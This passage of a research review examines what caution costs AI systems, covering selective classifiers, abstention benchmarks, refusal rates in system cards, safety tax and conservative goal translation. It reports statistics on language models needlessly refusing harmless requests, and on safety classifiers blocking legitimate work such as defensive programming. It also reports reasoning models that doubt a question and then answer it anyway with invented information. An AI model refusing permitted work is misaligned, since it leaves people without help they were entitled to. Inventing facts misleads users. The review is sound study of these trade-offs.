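| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | – | 21% | 45% | 60% | 78% |
| ImageNet, one guess | – | 26% | 49% | 65% | 87% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 38% | 59% | 88% | – | – |

The cells show coverage, the share of test images that the classifier answers. The ImageNet rows are for ResNet-50. With one guess, tightening the limit from 10 to 5 per cent lowers coverage by 16 points, and tightening it from 5 to 2 per cent lowers it by another 23.

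Later networks abstain less often. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. With one guess per image, the best reached 95 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent coverage, and 99 per cent at 47 per cent coverage. These are measured rates without a guarantee, which makes them slightly more favourable than those in the table.

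In the broadest comparison of methods, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, such as financial and medical records. They set coverage targets between 70 and 99 per cent. On two-class tasks, the methods met or exceeded their target in only about 40 to 57 per cent of tests, which is unsurprising because each threshold came from a finite sample. The shortfalls were mostly small. The best method fell no more than one point short of its target in 89 per cent of tests, and another fell no more than two points short in 98 per cent. Misses of more than 10 points were rare.

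An ensemble that averages its networks' softmax responses ranked first on error at every target, but each time at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it.

Pugnana and colleagues then applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to 16 of the methods. The strictest error limit they set was a tenth of the error from always guessing the most common class. Under that limit, the method with the highest coverage answered 56 per cent of inputs on average, the ensemble answered 48 per cent, and the method with the lowest coverage answered about 16 per cent. Some methods exceeded the limit, and the worst had an average error nearly three times as high as allowed. The procedure returns a threshold even when no threshold it tests meets the limit, and Geifman and El-Yaniv had warned that a badly skewed confidence score can leave the result far from the target.

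### Accuracy and ranking

A classifier has to abstain on some inputs simply because it gets them wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. If such a classifier is right on a share $A$ of all inputs, then under an error limit $r$ it can reach an answer coverage of

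$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{A}{1-r}\right)$$

The warehouse camera is right 90.5 per cent of the time. If it ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer 91.4 per cent of parcels with an error rate of 1 per cent, but it answers only 50 per cent. Its errors therefore account for about 9 points of its abstention, and imperfect ranking for the other 41. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network was 93.5 per cent accurate. With perfect ranking, it could have answered 94.5 per cent of images under the same 1 per cent error limit, but it answered 78.6 per cent. Its errors account for about 5 of its 21 points of abstention, and imperfect ranking for most of the rest.

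Galil and colleagues illustrate the importance of ranking with two programs that predict share prices. Program A is right 95 per cent of the time and is always 95 per cent confident. Program B is right only 40 per cent of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. B can therefore answer 40 per cent of questions without error. Abstaining cannot bring A's error rate below 5 per cent. Similarly, among the real networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than the smaller ViT-B/32-SAM, but it did not exceed 95 per cent accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every coverage below 50 per cent.

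*SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) contains the clearest recent test of ranking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, could zoom in on parts of an image before answering a question about it. A small second model, the selector, then scored each answer. One version of the selector was trained only to predict whether answers were correct. The SIEVES version was also trained to assess whether Gemini had zoomed in on the right place and whether its answer fitted what was there. Both scored the same answers, so any difference in coverage comes from ranking. The table also shows the coverage that perfect ranking would allow.

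| Question set | Error limit | Accuracy | Perfect ranking | Correctness-only selector | SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (fine detail) | 5% | 94.3% | 99% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images) | 1% | 90.1% | 91% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 63.2% | 67% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 20% | 43.6% | 55% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
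| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 81.4% | 90% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

Better ranking more than doubled coverage on the first four sets but hardly changed it on the last. On every set except V* Bench, coverage stayed far below what the model's accuracy would allow. OpenAI's o3, which was less accurate on four of the five sets, answered between 2 and 23 per cent of questions with SIEVES under the same limits.

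The lowest figures are sensitive to small numbers of errors, because a few among the most confident answers can reduce coverage to almost nothing. Under a 1 per cent error limit, one error in the first 50 answers puts the error rate above the limit until the classifier has given at least 100 answers. The gain on V* Bench also depends on the baseline, since an untrained selector reached 93.5 per cent there.

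Researchers disagree about how much temperature scaling helps. This method divides a network's raw outputs by a constant to make its confidence more realistic. Galil and colleagues found that it greatly improved ranking on ImageNet, whereas Rabanser and Papernot found that it left the shortfall on CIFAR-100 largely unchanged. Adjusting confidence can't help if the inputs stay in the same order. Temperature scaling can reorder them slightly, because each confidence also depends on the outputs for the other labels. Ensembles of separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most in Rabanser and Papernot's tests. Part of the shortfall can't be removed, because some inputs are ambiguous and even a perfect classifier would sometimes get them wrong.

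### The safety margin

To guarantee an error limit, the classifier's error rate on the labelled sample must be below that limit. Suppose the warehouse wants an error of at most 2 per cent and tests the strictest threshold, which gave 5 errors in 500 answers. The observed error is half the limit, but a classifier with a true error rate of 2 per cent would still make 5 or fewer errors about 6.5 per cent of the time, so the sample is too small for even a 95 per cent guarantee. At 99.9 per cent certainty, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed is a little over 3 per cent.

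The gap between the sample error and the guaranteed error shrinks as the sample grows. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier answered about 14,800 sample images at the chosen threshold, and its 1.81 per cent error on them was low enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 2 per cent.

How often a classifier abstains also depends on how its designer searches for a threshold. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. If they test 1,001 thresholds and allow a 10 per cent chance of error overall, the standard correction allows each test only about a 0.01 per cent chance, so a threshold has to pass by a wide margin. Their alternative starts with the strictest threshold, moves to laxer ones and stops at the first that fails. Each test can then use the full 10 per cent, and this was much less conservative in their experiments.

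A weaker promise needs a smaller margin. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, guarantees only that the error is within the limit on average over possible samples, so the threshold from a particular sample may exceed it. With an error limit of $\alpha$ and $n$ labelled examples, the margin is

$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one example is removed. For a limit of 5 per cent, 5,000 examples and an average $K$ of 5, the margin is about 0.2 points.

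### Unfamiliar inputs

None of these guarantees hold when the inputs change. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, distinguish covariate shift, where the same classes look different (paintings of cats instead of photographs), from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Under either kind of shift, a cautious classifier often abstains too little.

Pugnana and colleagues tested this with images made of random pixels, all of which a classifier should decline. The best method was an ensemble that abstains when its networks' outputs are too uncertain. On average across the 20 image datasets, it still answered 15 per cent of the noise images when its threshold was set to answer 70 per cent of normal images, and 46 per cent when it was set to answer 99 per cent. At the same settings, the ensemble that had ranked first on ordinary error averaged 22 and 70 per cent. On one set of microscope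 images, most methods answered nearly all the noise images.

Changes milder than random pixels also do damage. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the corruption grew, the classifiers were confident about more of their errors, so accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the level that perfect ranking would allow. A designer would have to raise the threshold to stay within the old error limit, and would need labelled examples of the new inputs to find the right one.

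Rodriguez and Rohrbach's results also come from shifted inputs. They trained the selector on other images and on answers from a different model, which may explain part of the low coverage. Heng and Soh aim to make the score more robust. Their score compares a new input's distance from training inputs the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong, and it outperformed existing scores in their tests under covariate shift.

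In theory, abstention can protect a classifier against any distribution shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a framework in which the learner has labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. The learner aims to make few errors on the new inputs and abstain on few of the old ones, without assuming that the two distributions are related. This goal does not limit abstention on the new inputs, so a classifier could meet it by abstaining on all of them.

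### Rare classes

An overall abstention rate can hide large differences between groups of inputs. Pugnana and colleagues examined seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the inputs. At 70 per cent coverage, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rarer class's share of answered inputs to less than half its share of all inputs. For the worst method, the ratio of the two shares was 0.375. If the rarer class makes up 20 per cent of inputs, a classifier with that ratio declines about 74 per cent of that class and 19 per cent of the other. Two methods designed for unbalanced data kept the ratio close to 1.

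These figures concern the classes the system predicts, not groups of people, but they affect who gets an automatic decision. A bank's classifier might refer most bad loan applications to staff, who could start to treat the referral itself as a bad sign.

The inputs a classifier declines may also be the ones for which an answer would be most useful. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, point out that a system for predicting lung cancer may answer only the clear cases, in which radiologists need little help. Answer coverage counts every input equally, so it understates how much usefulness is lost when a system declines the cases where help is most needed.

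### Refusals and sequential decisions

When a classifier declines a parcel, a person reads the label, and the refusal does not affect the arrival of the next parcel. The net loss from each refusal is the penalty for the check minus the expected penalty for the errors it prevents, so it can never exceed the penalty for the check. If each check carries a penalty of 8 points, a hundred refusals lose at most 800 points.

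A robot that avoids an action has no such limit, because the action may be the only way to reach a part of the building where it could earn much more. It also never sees the states that would have followed, and its low estimates spread to other states. In practice, refusals aren't completely independent either. If a bank has a fixed number of staff to check applications, one refusal may delay another.

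The total number of abstentions can be limited if the learner receives the correct label each time it abstains. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a learner that starts with a finite set of possible rules, answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks for the label. This learner never makes an error. With $N$ rules, it abstains at most $N-1$ times, whatever the order of inputs, because each label it requests eliminates at least one rule.

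That limit can still be very high. Suppose that exactly one of a million possible inputs is positive and the learner doesn't know which. It may have to ask about 999,999 of them, whereas a learner that always answers "negative" makes a single error and then knows the rule. More generally, a learner that may make up to $k$ errors, and sees the correct label after every input, needs at most

$$(k+1)\,N^{1/(k+1)}$$

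abstentions. For a million rules, permitting one error reduces the maximum from 999,999 to 2,000, and permitting two reduces it to 300. Both limits assume that the correct rule is in the original set.

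## Does the price of caution fall as models become more capable?

Developers test how often each new language model declines to answer, so caution has been measured at many levels of ability. Recent models refuse few harmless requests, and some decline factual questions while losing few correct answers. But newer models usually differ from older ones in training as well as ability. In the comparison that comes closest to varying only size, larger models were hardly better at recognising when to decline.

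Two models can abstain equally often but differ in how often they do so needlessly. Suppose each faces 100 questions, 40 of which have no answer. Model A declines 36 of the 40 unanswerable questions and 4 of the 60 answerable ones, while Model B declines 20 of each kind. Both abstain 40 per cent of the time, but A needlessly declines 7 per cent of the answerable questions and B declines 33 per cent. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, which is 90 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, and it happens to be the same as recall for both models in this example.

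### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one, the model must say how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, concern events after the model's training, or depend on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues also made unanswerable versions of standard mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. A reply counted as an abstention if it asked for the missing information, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades were right on 88 per cent of a sample that people checked.

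Average recall over all the datasets was nearly the same for the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. Because the three models belong to one family, this comparison holds training roughly fixed, though Meta may have tuned each size a little differently. Large commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than much smaller open ones.

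Training made more of a difference. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in writing out long chains of reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning models gave more correct answers but abstained less often when they should have, by 24 per cent on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects of the extra training. Each pair shares its architecture and earlier training, so the reasoning training is the likely cause. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) instead of 512, raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

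The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, an instruction listing when to abstain improved recall without much loss of precision, so the models could have been more cautious without becoming more capable.

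Precision was generally high to begin with, so few of the abstentions were unnecessary. The main problem on this benchmark is too little caution. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a smaller test, of 50 questions, in which models were told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no unsupported claims, but they also declined 10 per cent of the questions they could have answered, which is at most five questions. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still answered some questions on which the evidence conflicted.

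### Facts the model may not know

When a question does have an answer, a model should abstain if it probably doesn't know it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanies a paper of the same title, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |
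| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The newer model abstains on half the questions. Compared with the older model, it answers only 2 percentage points fewer questions correctly and 49 points fewer incorrectly. It does more net good than the older model if a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good. The two models may know different facts, so the 2 points are only a rough estimate of what the newer model lost by abstaining. Measuring that loss directly would require making it answer every question and counting how many of the withheld answers were right.

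OpenAI attributes the older pattern to incentives. Most tests count only correct answers, and o4-mini is the better model by that measure. On such tests, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" gets nothing.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones and gives zero for an abstention. When Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, introduced it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. The values in the table below are calculated from an earlier set of results and from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in late 2026. The calculations use accuracy and the net score for three of the models in the table. For Gemini 4 Carbon, they use the net score and the hallucination rate, which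 is the share of wrong answers among the questions not answered correctly.

| Model | Version of test | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

(Rounding makes the third row add up to 101.) Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but gave 18 points fewer wrong answers. Its knowledge had hardly changed, so the gain came from better decisions about when to answer. The two versions of the test aren't directly comparable because the newer one leaves out questions that had become too easy, which makes Gemini 4 Carbon's results more impressive.

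The two late-2026 models differ in how readily they abstain. Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it does better overall only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. Gemini 4 Argon is more cautious still, and gave a wrong answer in only 4 per cent of the cases where it failed to give a correct one. Its net score was no higher than 46, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly and left about half or more without a full answer. Abstention therefore varies widely even among models of the same generation.

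Greater capability does not always make a model's abstentions less wasteful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. The additional answers therefore brought no net gain, and they would bring a net loss wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

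### Evidence about scientific claims

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) used six language models, from the small Flan-T5-large to GPT-5.2, to break scientific claims and questions into simpler conditions. In every run, the same checking program compared each condition with the evidence, and the system abstained when the program's confidence was low. Differences in the models' ability hardly mattered because the checking program made most of the decision.

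One of the two tests, PubMedQA, consists of questions about medical abstracts. When the system declined to answer the 20 per cent of questions on which it was least confident, the error rate on the rest rose slightly with all six models. Declining questions at random would have left the error rate about the same. With GPT-5.2, abstaining reduced correct answers from 35 to about 27.5 per cent of all questions.

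On SciFact, a test of scientific claims, abstaining at the same rate lowered the error from about 60 to 51 per cent. But a version of the system that skipped the evidence check and defaulted to a non-committal verdict scored 100 per cent, which implies that "not enough information" was the right label for every claim in the test. The result therefore shows only that abstaining removed some unjustified definite verdicts, since there were no correct ones to lose. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that a good abstention rule matters more than the choice of model. But the models all used the same checking program, which would tend to produce that result however much they differed.

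### Refusals of harmless requests

Language models also refuse requests that seem dangerous, and some tests measure only how often they do. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) uses 166 prompts of kinds that leading models typically refuse, and a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. GPT-5 scored 11.3 and the older GPT-4o scored 17.7, so the newer model refused more often. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it did not. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds lower refusal rates in newer GPT and Claude models than in earlier ones, but a slightly higher rate in a newer Qwen model. Many of these refusals may be appropriate, so the rates don't measure how much performance the models lose through caution.

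Over-refusal tests use requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, combines 962 prompts from OR-Bench with 214 from XSTest and counts the refusals. Developers also run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers harmless and harmful requests in seven languages. "Chat app" means the model also received the app's standing instructions, or system prompt.

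| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, chat app | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, chat app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

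The clearest comparison is within a single row, where only the instructions change. The app's instructions make Fable 5.1 refuse about 3 more of every 1,000 harmless requests and respond safely to 49 more of every 1,000 harmful ones.

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused almost the same tiny share of harmless requests as Fable 5 but handled fewer harmful ones safely, so it had become more permissive. In the chat app, the two models handled harmful requests equally well, but Fable 5.1 needlessly refused only about 3 harmless requests per 1,000, down from 6 for Fable 5. Anthropic may have achieved this reduction through greater ability, different training or better instructions, but the figures aren't enough to tell which.

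The trend hasn't been steady either. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 0.13 per cent for the older Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and also handles harmful requests more safely. This rules out the possibility that OpenAI merely made the model more permissive, but better training, rather than greater capability, could still explain the gain. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to users it has flagged as high-risk, so the same model's refusal rate can vary without any change in its capabilities.

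In everyday use, refusals are somewhat more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 100,000 English requests that people had sent to chatbots:

| Model | Refused | Changed the subject | Asked for clarification | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 94.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 93.6% |

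The refusal rates are upper limits on needless refusals, because some of the requests may have been harmful even after the collection's makers removed toxic ones.

### Greater ability as a reason for more caution

A more capable model can do more damage if misused, which gives its developer a reason to restrict it more. Anthropic, for example, uses separate programs called classifiers to screen for dangerous requests. It gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work. They block more defensive programming tasks than the classifiers for the less capable Opus 5, but fewer than those for Fable 5. The refusal rates in Anthropic's table do not account for these classifiers.

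Classifiers can account for most needless refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on harmless prompts designed to sound harmful, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent.

How much a user loses when a classifier blocks a request depends on whether another model answers it. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the requests that classifiers had blocked for Fable 5, so the user lost only the difference in quality between the two models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that developers who connected to Fable 5 directly received no answer unless they had set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no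 fallback.

A developer can also lower the refusal rate by changing its rules. Anthropic began to let all users of Opus 5 search source code for security flaws, which its earlier safeguards had blocked. This change helped security researchers whether or not the model had become any better at recognising harmless requests.

### Reasoning lost to safety training

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks that it doesn't refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this loss, the safety tax, by comparing a model with itself before the training:

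$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Here $J$ is performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model afterwards. A model that solved 70 per cent of a problem set before safety training and 63 per cent afterwards would have a safety tax of 7 percentage points. Both terms use the same starting model, so this comparison is better controlled than one between successive commercial releases.

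*Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that had reasoning training and then safety training. The reasoning training improved reasoning but made the models less safe, and the safety training then restored safety but worsened reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more. An earlier study in the survey found that models got worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback.

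The training method affects the size of the loss. According to the survey, merging models reduced the loss more than the alternatives in the earlier study, but a small loss remained. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, such as using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning and leaving the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during training. A lower safety tax in a newer model might therefore reflect a better training method. To test whether ability itself reduces the loss, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same safety training and compare each model's performance before and after.

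### Larger networks and datasets in offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test in principle, because an experimenter can enlarge the network or the dataset without changing the algorithm. In theory, more data reduces the loss from pessimism, since the penalty for uncertainty shrinks. The pessimistic warehouse robot chose the side aisle, at 65, over the ramp, which had a low estimate of 60 after 25 logged trips. With 45 trips and the same average, the ramp's low estimate would have been just over 65, and the robot would have taken it. Even a million more trips down the corridor would not have changed the robot's choice.

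*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent trained on 40 Atari video games with a version of conservative Q-learning. Its performance rose with the size of the network, up to 80 million parameters. The agent also played better than the policies that had produced its data, even when those policies were poor. The rise in performance doesn't show that pessimism does less harm in larger networks, because an agent trained without the conservative penalty might have improved as much.

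More data hasn't always helped. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) trained offline agents on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual and found that many standard methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. The paper attributes this mainly to long tasks, which let errors in the estimates build up. Methods that shortened the chain of estimates made better use of the additional data. This fits the results of NEUBAY and CPQL, which also use longer training targets. If long chains of estimates limit an agent's performance, neither a larger dataset nor a lighter penalty will recover all of the lost return.

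## How well do these results predict the price of conservative goal translation?

In most experiments so far, researchers knew the true reward or the right answer, so they could calculate how much a cautious agent had lost. When an agent has to translate its goal into a new model of the world, there may be nobody who knows which translation is right. No published experiment appears to have measured how much an agent loses by taking only actions that are acceptable under every plausible translation of its goal. The existing results help predict what would make that loss larger or smaller, but they are little help in estimating its size.

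### A model with three translations

Let $U_1,\dots,U_n$ be the plausible translations of one old goal, each of which assigns a value $U_i(a)$ to every plan $a$. The worst-case rule chooses the plan

$$a_c = \arg\max_a\, \min_i\, U_i(a)$$

If $U_k$ is the true translation, the price of caution is

$$\text{price} = \max_a U_k(a) - U_k(a_c)$$

The comparison agent here knows the right translation and picks the best plan under it.

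Suppose the diamond-maker from the first section has three equally likely translations of its goal. Carbon-14 is acceptable under two of them and waste under the third. Plan A uses a large store of mixed carbon, plan B uses a small store of nearly pure carbon-12, and the default is to do nothing.

| Plan | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_3$ | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −1 | −1 | 6.33 |
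| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cautious agent following the worst-case rule picks B. It loses 6 if the first translation is true, 7 if the second is, and nothing if the third is, which averages 4.33. A neutral agent picks A and still loses 1 on average, because it doesn't know which translation is right. Ambiguity therefore accounts for 1 point of the cautious agent's average loss, and caution for the other 3.33.

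Without plan B, the worst-case rule makes the cautious agent fall back on the default and lose 6.67 on average, while the neutral agent still picks A and loses 0.33. Almost all of the cautious agent's loss now comes from caution.

The reasoning behind Jin, Yang and Wang's guarantee for offline agents gives a similar bound here. If $a^*$ is the best plan under the true translation, then

$$\text{price} \;\le\; U_k(a^*) - \min_i U_i(a^*)$$

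The loss from conservative goal translation can't exceed the gap between the best plan's true value and the lowest value any candidate translation gives it, however much the translations disagree about other plans. If the third translation is true, the best plan is B, whose lowest value is also its true value, so the loss is zero. If the first is true, the gap is 10 − (−1) = 11 and the actual loss is 6. This limit isn't guaranteed if the true translation isn't among the candidates.

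### Milder rules

*Conservative* can also mean something less strict. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* describes a human assistant who, when confused or torn, does only what he considers "clearly good in all respects", or stops to ask. An agent could likewise accept any plan that is at least as good as the default under every translation, then choose the one with the highest average value across translations.

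If we add a plan C with values of 9, 8 and 1 to the table, the acceptable plans are B and C. The worst-case rule still picks B, because B's lowest value is 2 and C's is 1, and it loses 4.33 on average. The milder rule picks C and loses 1.33 on average. Both rules choose only plans that every translation accepts, so in this example most of the worst-case rule's loss comes from ranking the acceptable plans by their lowest value.

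A third rule minimises the largest possible loss, which is 3 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so it also picks C. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the same choice of rule for an agent with one goal and many possible training situations. It shows that training to maximise the worst-case value can leave an agent with the wrong goal when some situations offer little reward whatever the agent does. The third translation is similar, because its best plan is worth only 2. Yet the worst-case rule gives up 6 or 7 points under the other translations to avoid a loss of 3 under this one.

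### Sources of competing translations

The AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes "model splintering" as the breakdown of the concepts a goal was built on. Armstrong's example is the ether, which physicists stopped believing in. After such a breakdown, several replacements may fit the old goal equally well.

In the corridor problem, de Blanc's program generates translations by searching for two maps, one from the new model's states to the old model's and one back, that let each model predict what happens in the other. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to. The search starts from random maps and improves them in small steps. Ten runs settled on several different solutions, and de Blanc kept the best one. In that solution, the middle cell of the five-cell corridor corresponds to the second and third cells of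 the old corridor, with a probability of about one half each.

The uncertainty about the middle cell made no difference to an agent whose goal was the right-hand end. If the goal were the second cell from the left, De Blanc's map would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. A worst-case agent would consider both ways of matching the middle cell and value it at 0. The agent would lose nothing while the second cell was free, since that cell is worth 1 either way. If a crate blocked that cell, the agent would give up about an even chance of reaching its goal.

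*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where the wrong translation is dangerous. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the AI's internal model contains. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the AI's knowledge into human terms. Another, the human simulator, answers as a person would after watching the camera footage. If the human trainers never make a mistake, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training. They differ when a thief fakes what the camera shows so well that no person could tell.

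A cautious AI could require both reporters to confirm that the diamond is safe. It would reject the thief's deception, because the direct translator would answer no. It would also reject plans that protect the diamond but look bad on camera. The safeguard works only if the direct translator is among the candidates, and Christiano and colleagues found no training method that guarantees this. They are also most worried about "messy" mismatches between human and machine concepts, for which a designer may be unable to produce a tidy list of translations.

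### The closest experiments

The closest experiment to a direct test uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

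Their algorithm also examined 50 of the new levels, without reward information, and produced two candidate reward functions that matched these two goals. One agent, which they call prudent, maximised the average of the two candidates. A person picked the correct candidate for another agent.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
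| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent told which candidate is right | 71.70% |

The prudent agent got the coin in 6.3 per cent fewer of all levels than the informed agent, and kept 61 per cent of the informed agent's improvement over the simple program. But the prudent agent maximises an average, so it is neutral in the sense used here. Its shortfall corresponds to the 1 point that the neutral diamond-maker loses to ambiguity, not to the additional loss from caution.

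A worst-case agent might have done about as well, since a character can often collect the coin and then run to the right. Closing the right-hand exit once the character had taken the coin would make the test harder, because no plan could then satisfy both goals. Armstrong and colleagues report one figure per agent, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

Another experiment, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), measures the performance lost by following a true worst-case rule, but the agent is uncertain about the world instead of the goal. The agent plays a slot machine with two arms that pay out 70 and 30 per cent of the time. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally deducts 1,000 points. The worst-case agent does not assign a probability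 to the world being risky, while the neutral agent starts with one and updates it. Regret is measured relative to an agent that knows which world it is in.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Neutral agent's initial estimate | Worst-case agent's median regret | Neutral agent's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |

In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4 points on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. The worst-case agent gave up nearly all the benefit of the better arm, but it avoided a loss of about 600 points in risky worlds when the neutral agent's estimate was badly wrong. If these medians are typical, caution is worthwhile compared with that neutral agent when more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky. A worst-case rule can't use this threshold because it ignores how likely the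 bad case is.
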